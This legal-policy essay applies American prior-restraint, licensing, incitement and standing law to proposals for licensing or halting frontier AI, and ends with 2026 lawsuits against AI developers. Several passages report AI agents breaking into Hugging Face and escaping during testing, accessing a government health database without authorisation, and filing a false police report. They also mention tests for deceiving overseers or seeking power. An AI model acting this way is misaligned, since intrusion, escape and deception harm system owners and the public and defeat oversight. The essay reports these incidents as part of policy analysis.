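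Chilson and Whitehair (2024), writing for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, argue in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)* that the government should act against concrete misuse after it happens, whether a model is open or closed. This approach suits fraud or spam, where courts can identify a culprit and compensate a victim, but not mass death, for which no defendant could compensate. That objection supports giving the government some power to act in advance, but it doesn't settle how much proof the government needs before using it. Courts have answered that question differently for orders against a particular publication and for licensing systems that cover a whole class of works.

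### Orders against a particular publication

Jay Near edited the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper that accused officials of misconduct and of protecting criminals. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)*, the police chief stopped vendors from selling it, saying it was "inciting to riot". The county attorney then used a Minnesota statute that let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The resulting order barred Near from publishing any such paper again, and he could be punished for contempt of court if he did. A publisher could avoid suppression under the statute only by proving that the charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives.

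Five justices held in *Near* that this was "of the essence of censorship". The officials could still sue for libel, but the state could not silence the paper in advance. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed for exceptional cases. In wartime, for example, a government could stop a newspaper from printing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". The chain of events in the troopship example is very short, because the enemy already exists, has the means to sink the ship, and needs only the sailing date.

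Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), six justices ruled for the newspapers four days after hearing argument. In an unsigned opinion of three paragraphs, the Court held that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying the restraint, but it did not define that burden. All nine justices also wrote separate opinions.

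The test lawyers now quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart believed the government was right about some of the documents, but he voted against it because he could not say that publishing any of them would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Some later accounts, including Mark and Scher's, wrongly credit this test to the unsigned opinion.

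Stewart's standard is still a fair guide to what a majority required in that case. Justice William Brennan wanted proof at least as strong and rejected any restraint on the press based on "surmise or conjecture". He complained that the government had argued throughout that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would not have let the government block the news at all. With Stewart and White, that makes five votes for Stewart's standard or a stricter one. White's vote was conditional, though. He was confident that publication would do substantial damage, and he sided with the newspapers "at least in the absence of" a statute authorising and limiting court orders against publication.

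White also doubted that a vaguer standard, such as "grave and irreparable danger", could limit later cases, because the documents would stay sealed and later judges would not know how dangerous they had been. The same problem would arise if a court blocked the release of an AI model because of secret test results. Later judges would know that the model had been dangerous enough to block, but not what it could do.

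Eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a trial judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, did block a publication. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland maintained that all his information was already public. The government submitted an affidavit from the physicist Hans Bethe, who did not believe that scientists outside the weapons programme knew the design concepts Morland described. Warren barred publication of the article's technical parts, first temporarily on 9 March and then until trial.

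Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb, though he did not think anyone could build one in a basement. He noted that only five countries had the weapon twenty-six years after the first American explosion. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case for three reasons. Those documents were historical, the government had not explained convincingly how they threatened national security, and no statute had covered them. Here, the Atomic Energy Act prohibited anyone from disclosing weapon design data with reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

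But his central argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". A mistake against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a mistake against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Warren found that the government had met Stewart's test, though Brennan had refused to accept words like "could". Like multiplying the size of an extinction by its chance, the argument also has no clear limit, because a large enough harm can justify a restraint however unlikely it is. Warren had a stronger basis for his ruling than an AI regulator would have, because nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb does. He had to predict only how much the article would help someone build one, while a judge asked to block a model would often also have to predict what the weapon itself could do.

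The order then became pointless. Mark and Scher recount that another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing the sources for the bomb's design, and the government dropped its case. *The H-Bomb Case* puts the restraint at six months and nineteen days. *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so it is not binding precedent.

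An order against publishing a model's weights might last longer than one against publishing an idea, which people can rediscover from public clues. Warren mentioned the scientist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Nobody can work out a frontier model's weights that way, and a rival would have to train its own model at great expense. The order would still achieve little if another developer had already published a comparable model. Warren answered that objection by saying that "time itself may be very important". A delay of several months could be worthwhile if people used it to repair software or prepare medical defences.

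### Film censors and the *Freedman* safeguards

A licensing system requires everyone to apply, including people whose work is harmless. In the early 1960s, Maryland required exhibitors to submit every film except newsreels to a board of censors, which approved those it considered "moral and proper". Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it. The state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film.

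The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman*. It allowed film licensing to continue but required procedures that would prevent the board from making the final decision. Courts and commentators usually discuss these procedures together with an older requirement of clear standards, which makes four safeguards in all.

The law must first specify when officials should grant or refuse a licence. *Freedman* left open whether Maryland's statute did so. The best-known statement of this requirement came four years later in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham*, where the Supreme Court required "narrow, objective, and definite standards". The Alabama city had let officials refuse a permit for a civil rights march on grounds as broad as public welfare or morals. Without definite standards, an official can refuse speakers he dislikes on any pretext, and a judge has nothing to measure the refusal against.

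The censor must also, within a "specified brief period", either issue the licence or go to court to stop the showing. Maryland's statute set no time limit for its board. Chicago's ordinance set limits that added up to 50 to 57 days before any judge became involved, and the Supreme Court held in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968) that this was too long.

A court must then decide quickly, and any restraint before its decision may only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision. The justices could establish the length of only one Maryland appeal, in which the first court's decision took four months and the exhibitor's final victory took six. They pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a better model. It provided a hearing one day after the parties had set out their positions and a ruling within two days after the hearing ended.

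Finally, the censor must start the court case and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Maryland's statute instead required the exhibitor to sue and prove that the film was protected, and few exhibitors had enough at stake in one film to pay for a long lawsuit.

Judges have come closest to reviewing a rule like the sample rule in *Bernstein*, a withdrawn decision on encryption exports in which the Ninth Circuit applied these safeguards to software. The majority held the licensing scheme unconstitutional because officials could refuse a licence on loosely defined national-security grounds, no deadline applied once they had referred an application to the president, and applicants had no meaningful access to a court.

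The *Freedman* safeguards were designed to separate obscene films, which the First Amendment does not protect, from the rest. Brennan, who wrote *Freedman*, considered it irrelevant in the Pentagon Papers case because the documents were protected speech, and he demanded far stronger proof. An AI agency could therefore follow every procedural step and still lose if the court held that the model it had refused to license was protected speech and that the evidence of danger was too weak.

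### How later cases relaxed the safeguards

Cities also license businesses and events for reasons unrelated to speech, and the Supreme Court has required fewer procedural safeguards for those licences. *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990) concerned a licensing ordinance for sexually oriented businesses. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for three justices, kept the deadline and the prompt court review but dropped the requirement that the city go to court and bear the burden of proof. She reasoned that the city was checking applicants' general qualifications, not judging the content of any film, and that a business that needed a licence to open at all had a much stronger reason to sue than an exhibitor with one film. Three other justices would have kept every safeguard.

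Dallas still lost because its ordinance did not limit the total time a licensing decision could take. The police chief had to decide within 30 days, but only after health, fire and building officials had approved the premises, and those officials had no deadline. An AI agency would make the same mistake if it promised a decision within 30 days of a completed safety evaluation but set no deadline for the evaluation.

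In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a group that campaigned to legalise marijuana challenged Chicago's permit requirement for park events with more than 50 people. The Court unanimously held that *Freedman*'s procedures do not apply to a content-neutral permit system, which needs only adequate standards and effective court review. Chicago's ordinance required officials to decide within 28 days and to explain any refusal. It listed 13 grounds for refusal, including "unreasonable danger" to health or safety, and the Court found the list specific enough.

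In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), a case about an adult bookstore in Colorado, the justices agreed that a licence applicant is entitled to a prompt court decision, not merely a prompt hearing. But the city did not have to write special deadlines for judges into its ordinance. Ordinary court procedures were enough because the licensing criteria, such as whether the applicant was old enough or had lied on the form, were simple and objective and left officials little room to suppress speech.

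The more judgment an official has to use, the less these cases help the government. Few official decisions will require as much judgment as deciding whether a new AI model could cause a catastrophe.

### Classified research and licensed models

Mark and Scher apply both lines of cases to AI. They expect courts to treat an order enforcing the classification of AI research as a "classic" prior restraint, subject to Stewart's test. They expect a licence requirement for models to count as an "administrative" prior restraint, subject to the four safeguards or, if it is content-neutral, to the looser rules in *Thomas*.

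Their model for classification is the Atomic Energy Act, under which some nuclear research is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. To illustrate the value of secrecy, they cite American scientists who withheld their discovery, around 1940, that graphite works well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made faulty measurements, rejected graphite, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The example shows that one missing result can delay a rival for years, but the American scientists kept the secret voluntarily.

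As Mark and Scher point out, stamping a paper "classified" does not stop anyone from publishing it. For that, the government would have to go to court with hard evidence of danger. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown what some agents will do, but it is not evidence that publishing a particular paper on training methods would surely and immediately injure the country. Before such a paper could lead to harm, someone would usually have to build the model, and then either a person would have to misuse it or the model would have to act harmfully on its own. A court that followed Stewart would almost always refuse to block publication.

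The government could instead prosecute people after they publish. White stressed in 1971 that denying an injunction would not protect the newspapers from criminal charges. Mark and Scher note that such prosecutions are rare, partly because a trial can reveal more of the secret. A prosecution would also come too late to keep the research from a foreign government.

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about model licensing. They argue that safety tests target conduct, such as deceiving overseers or seeking power, and call licensing "far from censorship". That last claim is historically doubtful, since the licensing of printers was the original prior restraint. *Freedman* also began from the same "heavy presumption" of invalidity that the Court applied to the Pentagon Papers. A licence requirement is more accurately described as a prior restraint that courts can sometimes uphold if its procedures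 are good.

The claim of content neutrality is again stronger for tests of hacking than for tests of what a model will explain about pathogens, and Mark and Scher accept that courts may well apply strict scrutiny to the pathogen tests. Chilson and Whitehair go further, arguing that any rule that makes developers train a model to answer in ways the government prefers is based on content. Mark and Scher cite research that gives this concern some technical support, in which training a model to write insecure code also made it more malicious in unrelated conversations. A rule aimed at one kind of answer could therefore change others that nobody meant to regulate.

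Mark and Scher's proposal is also inconsistent. It lists placing the burden on the government as a required safeguard, but describes a system in which companies must demonstrate safety before releasing anything. Aviation and drug regulators can work this way because they are not licensing speech. If a court decided that releasing a model was speech and that the agency was judging its content, it would probably not let the agency require companies to demonstrate safety first.

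Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible because if legislators leave the protections out and a court later finds that weights are speech, it could strike down the whole licensing requirement, perhaps just when the agency has found a dangerous model. Safeguards such as clear standards, deadlines and court review are also useful to developers and the public even if weights turn out not to be speech.

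Putting the burden of proof on the government as a precaution has a bigger drawback than adopting the other safeguards. The side with the burden loses when neither side can prove its case, so legislators who followed Vagle here would be choosing release whenever no one knew whether a model was dangerous, even though the Constitution might not have required it. They could reasonably adopt the other safeguards at once and think harder about this one.

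### Whether safety testing fits a deadline

*Teitel* held that 57 days was too long for a film board's review. A court that applied the case literally to AI might force an agency to decide whether to license a model before the agency understood it. A censor can watch a film in two hours, but an AI evaluator looks for abilities that may appear only under the right instructions, and can never be sure of having tried every relevant instruction.

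The justices in *Freedman* gave a partial answer. They declined to set rigid time limits and recognised that schedules differ between industries. Because distributors plan a film's opening well in advance, the justices suggested that a state could let them submit the film early enough for any court case to finish before it opened. AI developers could likewise submit early versions of a model during training, and the agency could prepare its tests before the final version existed. The federal government's voluntary review already provides for access up to 30 days before release. However, early submission works less well for a model than for a finished film, because the last stages of training can add new abilities.

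The agency can also meet a deadline without finishing its research. Using whatever results it has, it must either grant the licence or explain to a judge why it needs more time. Warren took 17 days to move from his temporary order to a fuller one in a case full of technical affidavits. His experience is only mildly encouraging, because he found that intelligent and patriotic experts disagreed, and he declined to appoint a panel because he thought it would only add more conflicting opinions. Judges also cannot personally test a disputed model the way they can watch a disputed film.

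The difficult case arises when the deadline passes and the danger is still unknown. The law accepts the risk of wrongly releasing a film because the harm is small, but legislators may not accept that risk for a model that might help kill millions of people. One compromise would require the developer to produce the evidence and leave the agency with the duty to persuade the court. *Freedman* allows a state to demand every film in advance. By the same reasoning, a state could demand a developer's test records, and the deadline would start only once the agency had received them. The agency would then no longer lose merely because the developer held all the information.

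### The sample rule against each safeguard

The sample rule's one clear standard, the compute threshold, determines which developers need approval but not what they must do to get it, and the rule never defines an "unacceptable" risk. The agency's lawyer would cite *Thomas*, where the Court found "unreasonable danger" specific enough for a park permit. But park officials have long experience with crowds, and a judge can compare one rally with another. Officials and judges have no comparable experience to help them decide what counts as an "unacceptable catastrophic risk", so the rule probably fails this safeguard even if a court considers it content-neutral.

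The bar on release plainly fails the requirement of a deadline, because it lasts "until" the developer succeeds, and the agency could keep asking for further tests without ever refusing. In *FW/PBS*, O'Connor considered unlimited time as dangerous as unlimited discretion, and that concern applies equally even if the agency doesn't care what opinions a model expresses.

The rule does not mention court review. Under *Littleton*, that omission would not matter if the criteria were simple and objective, because developers could rely on ordinary court procedures. With criteria this vague, a court would have much less reason to accept those procedures as sufficient. A developer still waiting for an answer might also have no decision to challenge.

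The burden of proof is expressly on the developer. That violates *Freedman* if the agency judges what a model might tell people. It may be lawful under *FW/PBS* and *Thomas* if the agency judges only what the model does to computers, since those cases don't require the agency to bear the burden in a content-neutral licensing system.

If a court accepted that releasing a model is expression, a developer could challenge a licensing rule without first applying for a licence, even if its model would clearly qualify for one. Freedman won his challenge even though Maryland conceded that it would have approved his film.

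## How close the harm must be: incitement and suits to halt AI development

Justice Stewart would have blocked publication of the Pentagon Papers only to prevent harm that was immediate as well as grave. Several other parts of American law also require *imminence*, meaning that harm must be close in time before the law may act. Judges developed this requirement most fully in cases about people who urged others to break the law. They apply a related requirement when asked to halt a dangerous activity, and several plaintiffs are now asking them to halt AI development.

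### From "clear and present danger" to *Dennis*

In 1917 Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official, had 15,000 anti-draft leaflets printed. A jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct recruitment, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction in *Schenck v. United States* (1919). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the government may punish words that create a "clear and present danger" of a harm Congress has power to prevent. In practice, even a slight danger could be enough. The plurality opinion in *Dennis v. United States* (1951) described the leaflet's most provocative sentence as a call for readers to do their share to uphold "the rights of the people of this country".

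Holmes proposed a stricter test eight months later in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States*, writing that the danger must be imminent and that the harm must threaten to follow "forthwith". Justice Louis Brandeis explained why in *Whitney v. California* (1927), which concerned Anita Whitney's conviction for helping to found a communist party. Brandeis wrote that if people have time to answer a bad argument, the remedy is more speech, and only an emergency justifies silencing anyone. He also thought the harm had to be serious, so a state could not suppress speech merely because some trespassing might follow.

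The Court relaxed the requirement early in the Cold War. Prosecutors charged Eugene Dennis and ten other leaders of the American Communist Party with conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, without accusing them of planning any particular attack. The Court upheld their convictions. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted appeals judge Learned Hand's test, under which courts ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction of speech needed to avoid the danger. Vinson denied that the government must "wait until the putsch is about to be executed". He considered it enough that the party's leaders had disciplined followers and would strike when they thought the time was ripe.

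### Numbers in the formula

Hand had used a similar calculation in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. He treated a precaution as reasonable if it cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. This works fairly well for barges, because they break loose often enough for people to estimate the odds.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a new AI model will kill all eight billion people. Discounted by its probability, the harm is 800,000 expected deaths, roughly as many as American road accidents cause in twenty years. Almost any restriction looks mild by comparison. Economists who study the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs have valued a life at about $5 million, and *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) uses that figure in a similar calculation. At that value, the official could defend any measure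 that removed the risk for less than $4 trillion. A measure costing $1 billion would be worthwhile even if the chance of extinction were one in 40 million.

Hand's formula allows only the restriction that is *necessary*, but this may be a weak limit. If a narrow rule removed nine-tenths of the danger in this example, 80,000 expected deaths would remain, and the same arithmetic would justify a broader rule to prevent them. The formula can also support the opposite policy, since a ban might delay a medicine that would stop a pandemic, or give the lead to a less careful developer abroad. If an opponent put the chance that the ban would cause extinction at 2 in 10,000, the formula would favour releasing the model, so the result depends on which speculative probability the judge accepts.

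Vinson did not estimate a probability in *Dennis*. He rejected the probability of success as the test and wrote that an attempted revolution was a sufficient evil for Congress to prevent even if it was "doomed from the outset". That removed much of the discount for improbability that was supposed to limit the formula. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), the Court read the same statute more narrowly and reversed the convictions of fourteen other Communists.

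### What *Brandenburg* and *Hess* exclude

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television crew to a rally and spoke on camera about possible "revengeance" against the federal government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), holding that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker aims at "inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. The Court overruled *Whitney* but cited *Dennis* in support of the new test, and it has never formally overruled *Dennis*.

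*Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows how strict the new test is. As a sheriff cleared antiwar demonstrators from a street in Bloomington, Gregory Hess shouted that they would take the street "later" or perhaps "again". Indiana convicted him of disorderly conduct. The Court reversed because Hess had at worst advocated "illegal action at some indefinite future time" and had not addressed any particular person or group.

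The intent requirement protects a speaker who foresees violence without seeking it, such as a novelist or a historian of terrorism. The likelihood requirement protects a speaker who calls for violence but whom nobody will follow. The imminence requirement protects even a serious speaker with willing followers if they plan to act next year, because the police and the speaker's opponents still have time to respond.

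The size of the harm is not part of the *Brandenburg* test. Someone who urges people to build a machine that will replace humanity in 2040 is as safe from prosecution as someone who urges them to block a road that year. *Brandenburg* therefore meets Dorf's demand that a limiting principle identify what is beyond the government's power, and officials cannot avoid that limit by imagining a larger disaster.

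### Instructions for a crime

*Brandenburg* governs advocacy, but a developer does not advocate anything by releasing a model. Regulators worry that the model's output will include instructions for making a weapon, or that the model will carry out an attack itself. Courts apply a separate body of law to people who explain how to commit crimes.

The leading case concerns *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers that Paladin Enterprises published in 1983. Ten years later, Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill Horn's former wife and their disabled eight-year-old son so that Horn would inherit the boy's $2 million settlement. Perry killed them both and the boy's nurse. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, Luttig (1997) listed ways Perry's conduct matched the manual, including the model of rifle, the home-made silencer and the distance from which he fired.

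The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting murder, and the Fourth Circuit let the suit proceed. According to *Hit Man Manual*, an entry in MTSU's First Amendment Encyclopedia, the judges read *Brandenburg* as protecting the abstract teaching of violence but not the preparation of people to commit it. The manual had been on sale for a decade, so Paladin could hardly have expected a murder "forthwith". The case was unusual because Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that it intended criminals to use the book. Paladin later settled.

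The ruling draws on an older rule that the First Amendment does not protect speech integral to a crime, such as an offer of a bribe. Congress applied similar reasoning in a statute that makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends a violent federal crime to follow, or knows that the student intends to commit one. Neither rule requires the harm to be imminent, and the statute instead limits liability by what the teacher intends or knows.

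That limit excludes nearly every frontier developer. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of people does not intend any of them to make a weapon and usually does not know that a particular customer plans to. An engineer who adapted a model for a terrorist group, however, would be in Paladin's position. *Rice* therefore does little to support a rule for all large models, but it does show that the Constitution sometimes allows the law to restrict instructions even when danger is not imminent. The government would still have to satisfy the ordinary tests for restricting speech and for licensing it.

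### Whether imminence comes too late

Legislators could adopt imminence as a general limit on AI rules even where the Constitution does not require it, but Brandeis's reason for the limit applies poorly here. Discussion can discredit a call for revolution, but it cannot stop a running program or make instructions for culturing a pathogen less effective. By the time an AI catastrophe is imminent, the model's weights may already be public. People may also fail to notice that it is imminent. OpenAI, for example, missed warnings for weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

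Hand saw the same difficulty in 1950. MTSU's *Dennis v. United States* recounts that he asked how long a government must wait to act after discovering a conspiracy. One answer is that it may act at the last moment when it could still prevent the harm. On this reading, harm is imminent when the chance to prevent it is about to disappear, even if the harm itself is some way off.

The idea has support in the law of self-defence. Suppose a kidnapper tells a captive that he will kill her in a week, and her only chance to overpower him is today. If the law strictly requires an imminent attack, she must wait. The Model Penal Code, a template that American legislators have drawn on since 1962, permits force that is "immediately necessary" on the present occasion, so she could act today.

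Courts have also recognized the dangers of that reading. In *State v. Norman* (1989), Judy Norman had shot her husband while he slept, after he had subjected her to two decades of extreme abuse. North Carolina's highest court refused to let a jury consider self-defence, partly because it feared that people would kill based on their own speculation about future assaults. Governments also have an incentive to stretch the meaning of imminence. In 2012 Attorney General Eric Holder defended lethal strikes on suspected terrorists abroad by including the "window of opportunity to act" in the definition of imminence. According to a Justice Department paper leaked a year later, officials did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

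The last-chance reading leads to different results at different stages of AI development and release. A regulator has to act before a developer publishes a model's weights, but can usually wait if the developer only sells access through its own servers. Training would normally leave time to act before release. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that assumption because the agents escaped during testing, but better containment would address such escapes more directly than a ban on training.

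These distinctions hold only if the regulator must also show that harm is likely. The captive in the example has an actual kidnapper who has announced his plan, and the Model Penal Code relaxes only the timing requirement. An official who didn't need such evidence could argue that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly in the next training run, so today is the last safe moment to act. The official could have made the same argument before every earlier run, and could extend it to chip sales. The last-chance reading is a useful limit when a hazard is demonstrated and well measured, but when the hazard is conjectural, it would restrain the government no more than *Dennis* did.

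### Standing and injunctions

Private groups that think the government has waited too long may ask a court to halt AI development. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical of such suits. A federal court can hear a suit only if the plaintiff has *standing*, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government would intercept their calls to contacts abroad. Five justices dismissed the case for lack of standing because the feared injury was not "certainly impending". It would occur only if officials targeted those contacts, chose this statute instead of another power, obtained a special court's approval, succeeded in the interception, and picked up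 the plaintiffs' own conversations. Some plaintiffs had paid to travel abroad to meet their contacts in person, but the majority held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. The Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of harm in some cases and has never fully explained how the two standards differ.

The standard in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is a "credible threat" of harm. It can be fairly lenient about timing. When restaurants challenged Berkeley's restrictions on natural gas in new buildings, the judges did not require them to say how soon the harm would occur. The standard is stricter about probability. In *Clean Air Council, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, et al* (2026), a case about hydrogen fluoride at oil refineries, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California found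 no credible threat "that a probabilistic harm will materialize". It dismissed the suit but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. Earlier that month, according to Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026), the Ninth Circuit found young people's injuries too speculative to trace to presidential orders on fossil fuels. Refinery accidents and climate change are much better documented than any AI catastrophe.

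A plaintiff with standing must meet another test to get a *preliminary injunction*, a court order issued before trial that requires or forbids some action. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups sought limits on naval sonar that they believed injured whales. The Ninth Circuit had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held that such harm must be likely, and that the judge must also weigh the chance of success at trial, the hardship to each side and the public interest. Extinction is irreparable, so a suit over it would depend on whether it was likely.

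### The suit against the Large Hadron Collider

One American court has already considered a request to halt research because it might destroy the Earth. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva in which physicists smash particles together. They feared that the collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also suggested that a "strangelet" might convert the planet into exotic matter, or that a magnetic monopole might start a runaway reaction.

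Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September without deciding whether any of this could happen. The plaintiffs relied on a statute that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Gillmor held that the collider was not a major federal action, because the United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost and had no vote on the council of CERN, the European laboratory that owns the machine. The plaintiffs also invoked Europe's precautionary principle, which Gillmor held was not part of American law. She wrote that Congress had not passed the statute to bring this debate into court, and quoted an earlier ruling that the political process was the proper forum for policy disagreements.

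In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit did consider the danger, but only briefly. It found that Wagner had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", and that speculative fear is not an injury. An order against American agencies would not have stopped CERN anyway. The judges did not explain how they knew the fear was speculative, and their ruling is not a precedent.

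Johnson considers what a judge would do if such a case ever reached the merits. Some courts had granted injunctions where a plaintiff raised "serious questions" and the balance of hardship tipped sharply in the plaintiff's favour. The balance always tips sharply when the possible loss of the planet is weighed against the loss of a physics experiment, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious. A judge cannot check the physics, and physicists who testify may fear for their careers or, if they believe the plaintiffs, for their lives. Judges normally screen expert evidence partly by looking at whether anyone can test a theory, but a test that confirmed the plaintiffs' theory would destroy the planet. They also look for general acceptance among scientists, but the plaintiffs in such a case are challenging the scientific community's own judgment.

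Cost-benefit analysis could not settle the case either, because defensible inputs gave opposite results. The judge and scholar Richard Posner had estimated that an earlier collider on Long Island would produce a net loss of $100 million. He put its research benefits at $2.1 billion over ten years, its costs at $1.7 billion, and the expected loss from extinction at $500 million, based on a one-in-ten-million chance each year. Johnson raised the annual benefit from $250 million to $350 million and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, which produced a net gain of $1.1 billion. With the more usual $5 million per life and Posner's odds, the expected loss from extinction would be $30 billion.

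Johnson proposes that the judge instead investigate the people who say the activity is safe. The judge would examine whether their theory is new and untested, whether their calculations are likely to contain mistakes, whether their organisation discourages doubt, and whether they stand to gain from a particular answer. Investigators of the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that struck the wing, which suggests that outsiders can assess these factors. Using this approach, Johnson found CERN's safety work troubling but did not conclude that a judge should stop the collider.

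The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode* instead describes the suit as an attempted "judicial veto" of valuable research. Johnson shares part of that worry. If judges stopped every project whose dangers they could not understand, any objector could halt any research that was complicated enough. They would in effect be applying maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. But if judges always dismissed these suits, scientists alone would assess the risks they impose on everyone else.

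Johnson's method suits AI developers better than it suited CERN, because outsiders can test models for many dangerous abilities, and investigators have already documented missed warnings. But *Winter* requires that a catastrophe be likely, and a judge who finds that a company's safety review was careless still does not know that, despite having good reason to distrust the company's assurances. The method is therefore more useful for deciding whether to order an independent review than whether to stop a project.

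### The 2026 suits against AI developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents the nonprofits.

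The groups' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face break-in, which they allege OpenAI discovered only days later. They add that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and submitted a false report to Philadelphia police. They also quote company leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

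These statements distinguish the case from *Sancho*, where the scientists running the experiment denied any danger. A company will find it awkward to call a fear fanciful after its chief executive has voiced it. But a chief executive's estimate is still a personal judgment of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, and "really, really badly" could describe many outcomes short of extinction. The statement about insurance concerns how large a disaster could be, not how likely it is.

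California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, and a court can order a company to stop them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs identify five such practices:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
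- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Hacking is already illegal, and the plaintiffs can point to completed incidents. But no statute obviously prohibits a company from developing a very capable AI system, so the plaintiffs try to use public nuisance law to challenge development itself. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that they base the nuisance claim on both past incidents and future harm. A judge who accepted only the hacking claim could order the companies to contain their agents without halting development of all new models.

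The choice of a state court also matters, because California's courts do not have to follow *Clapper*. Even so, a private plaintiff under this statute must have lost money or property. Swenson reports that the groups claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The majority in *Clapper* rejected a similar argument, but in 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify if it spends its own resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. The groups may get further than Sancho did, but they would still have to prove that the companies broke the law and that a freeze is the right remedy. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no response from any defendant.

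State attorneys general can get into court more easily because they can enforce consumer law without showing a loss of their own. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, it asked the court to bar the company from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The request was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, so part of what Florida wanted happened before any judge ruled on the danger. Eight more states sued in October. Claims Journal reports that they want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

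California filed its own suit against OpenAI on 16 November (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). It alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This is the most conventional of the theories, since the harm has happened and the court can ask who should have prevented it. Florida's case also starts from alleged injuries to real users, but proof of harm to teenagers would not establish a risk of catastrophe. The eight states seek the most open-ended order, because there is no agreed test for alignment with human values and OpenAI could not tell when it had complied.

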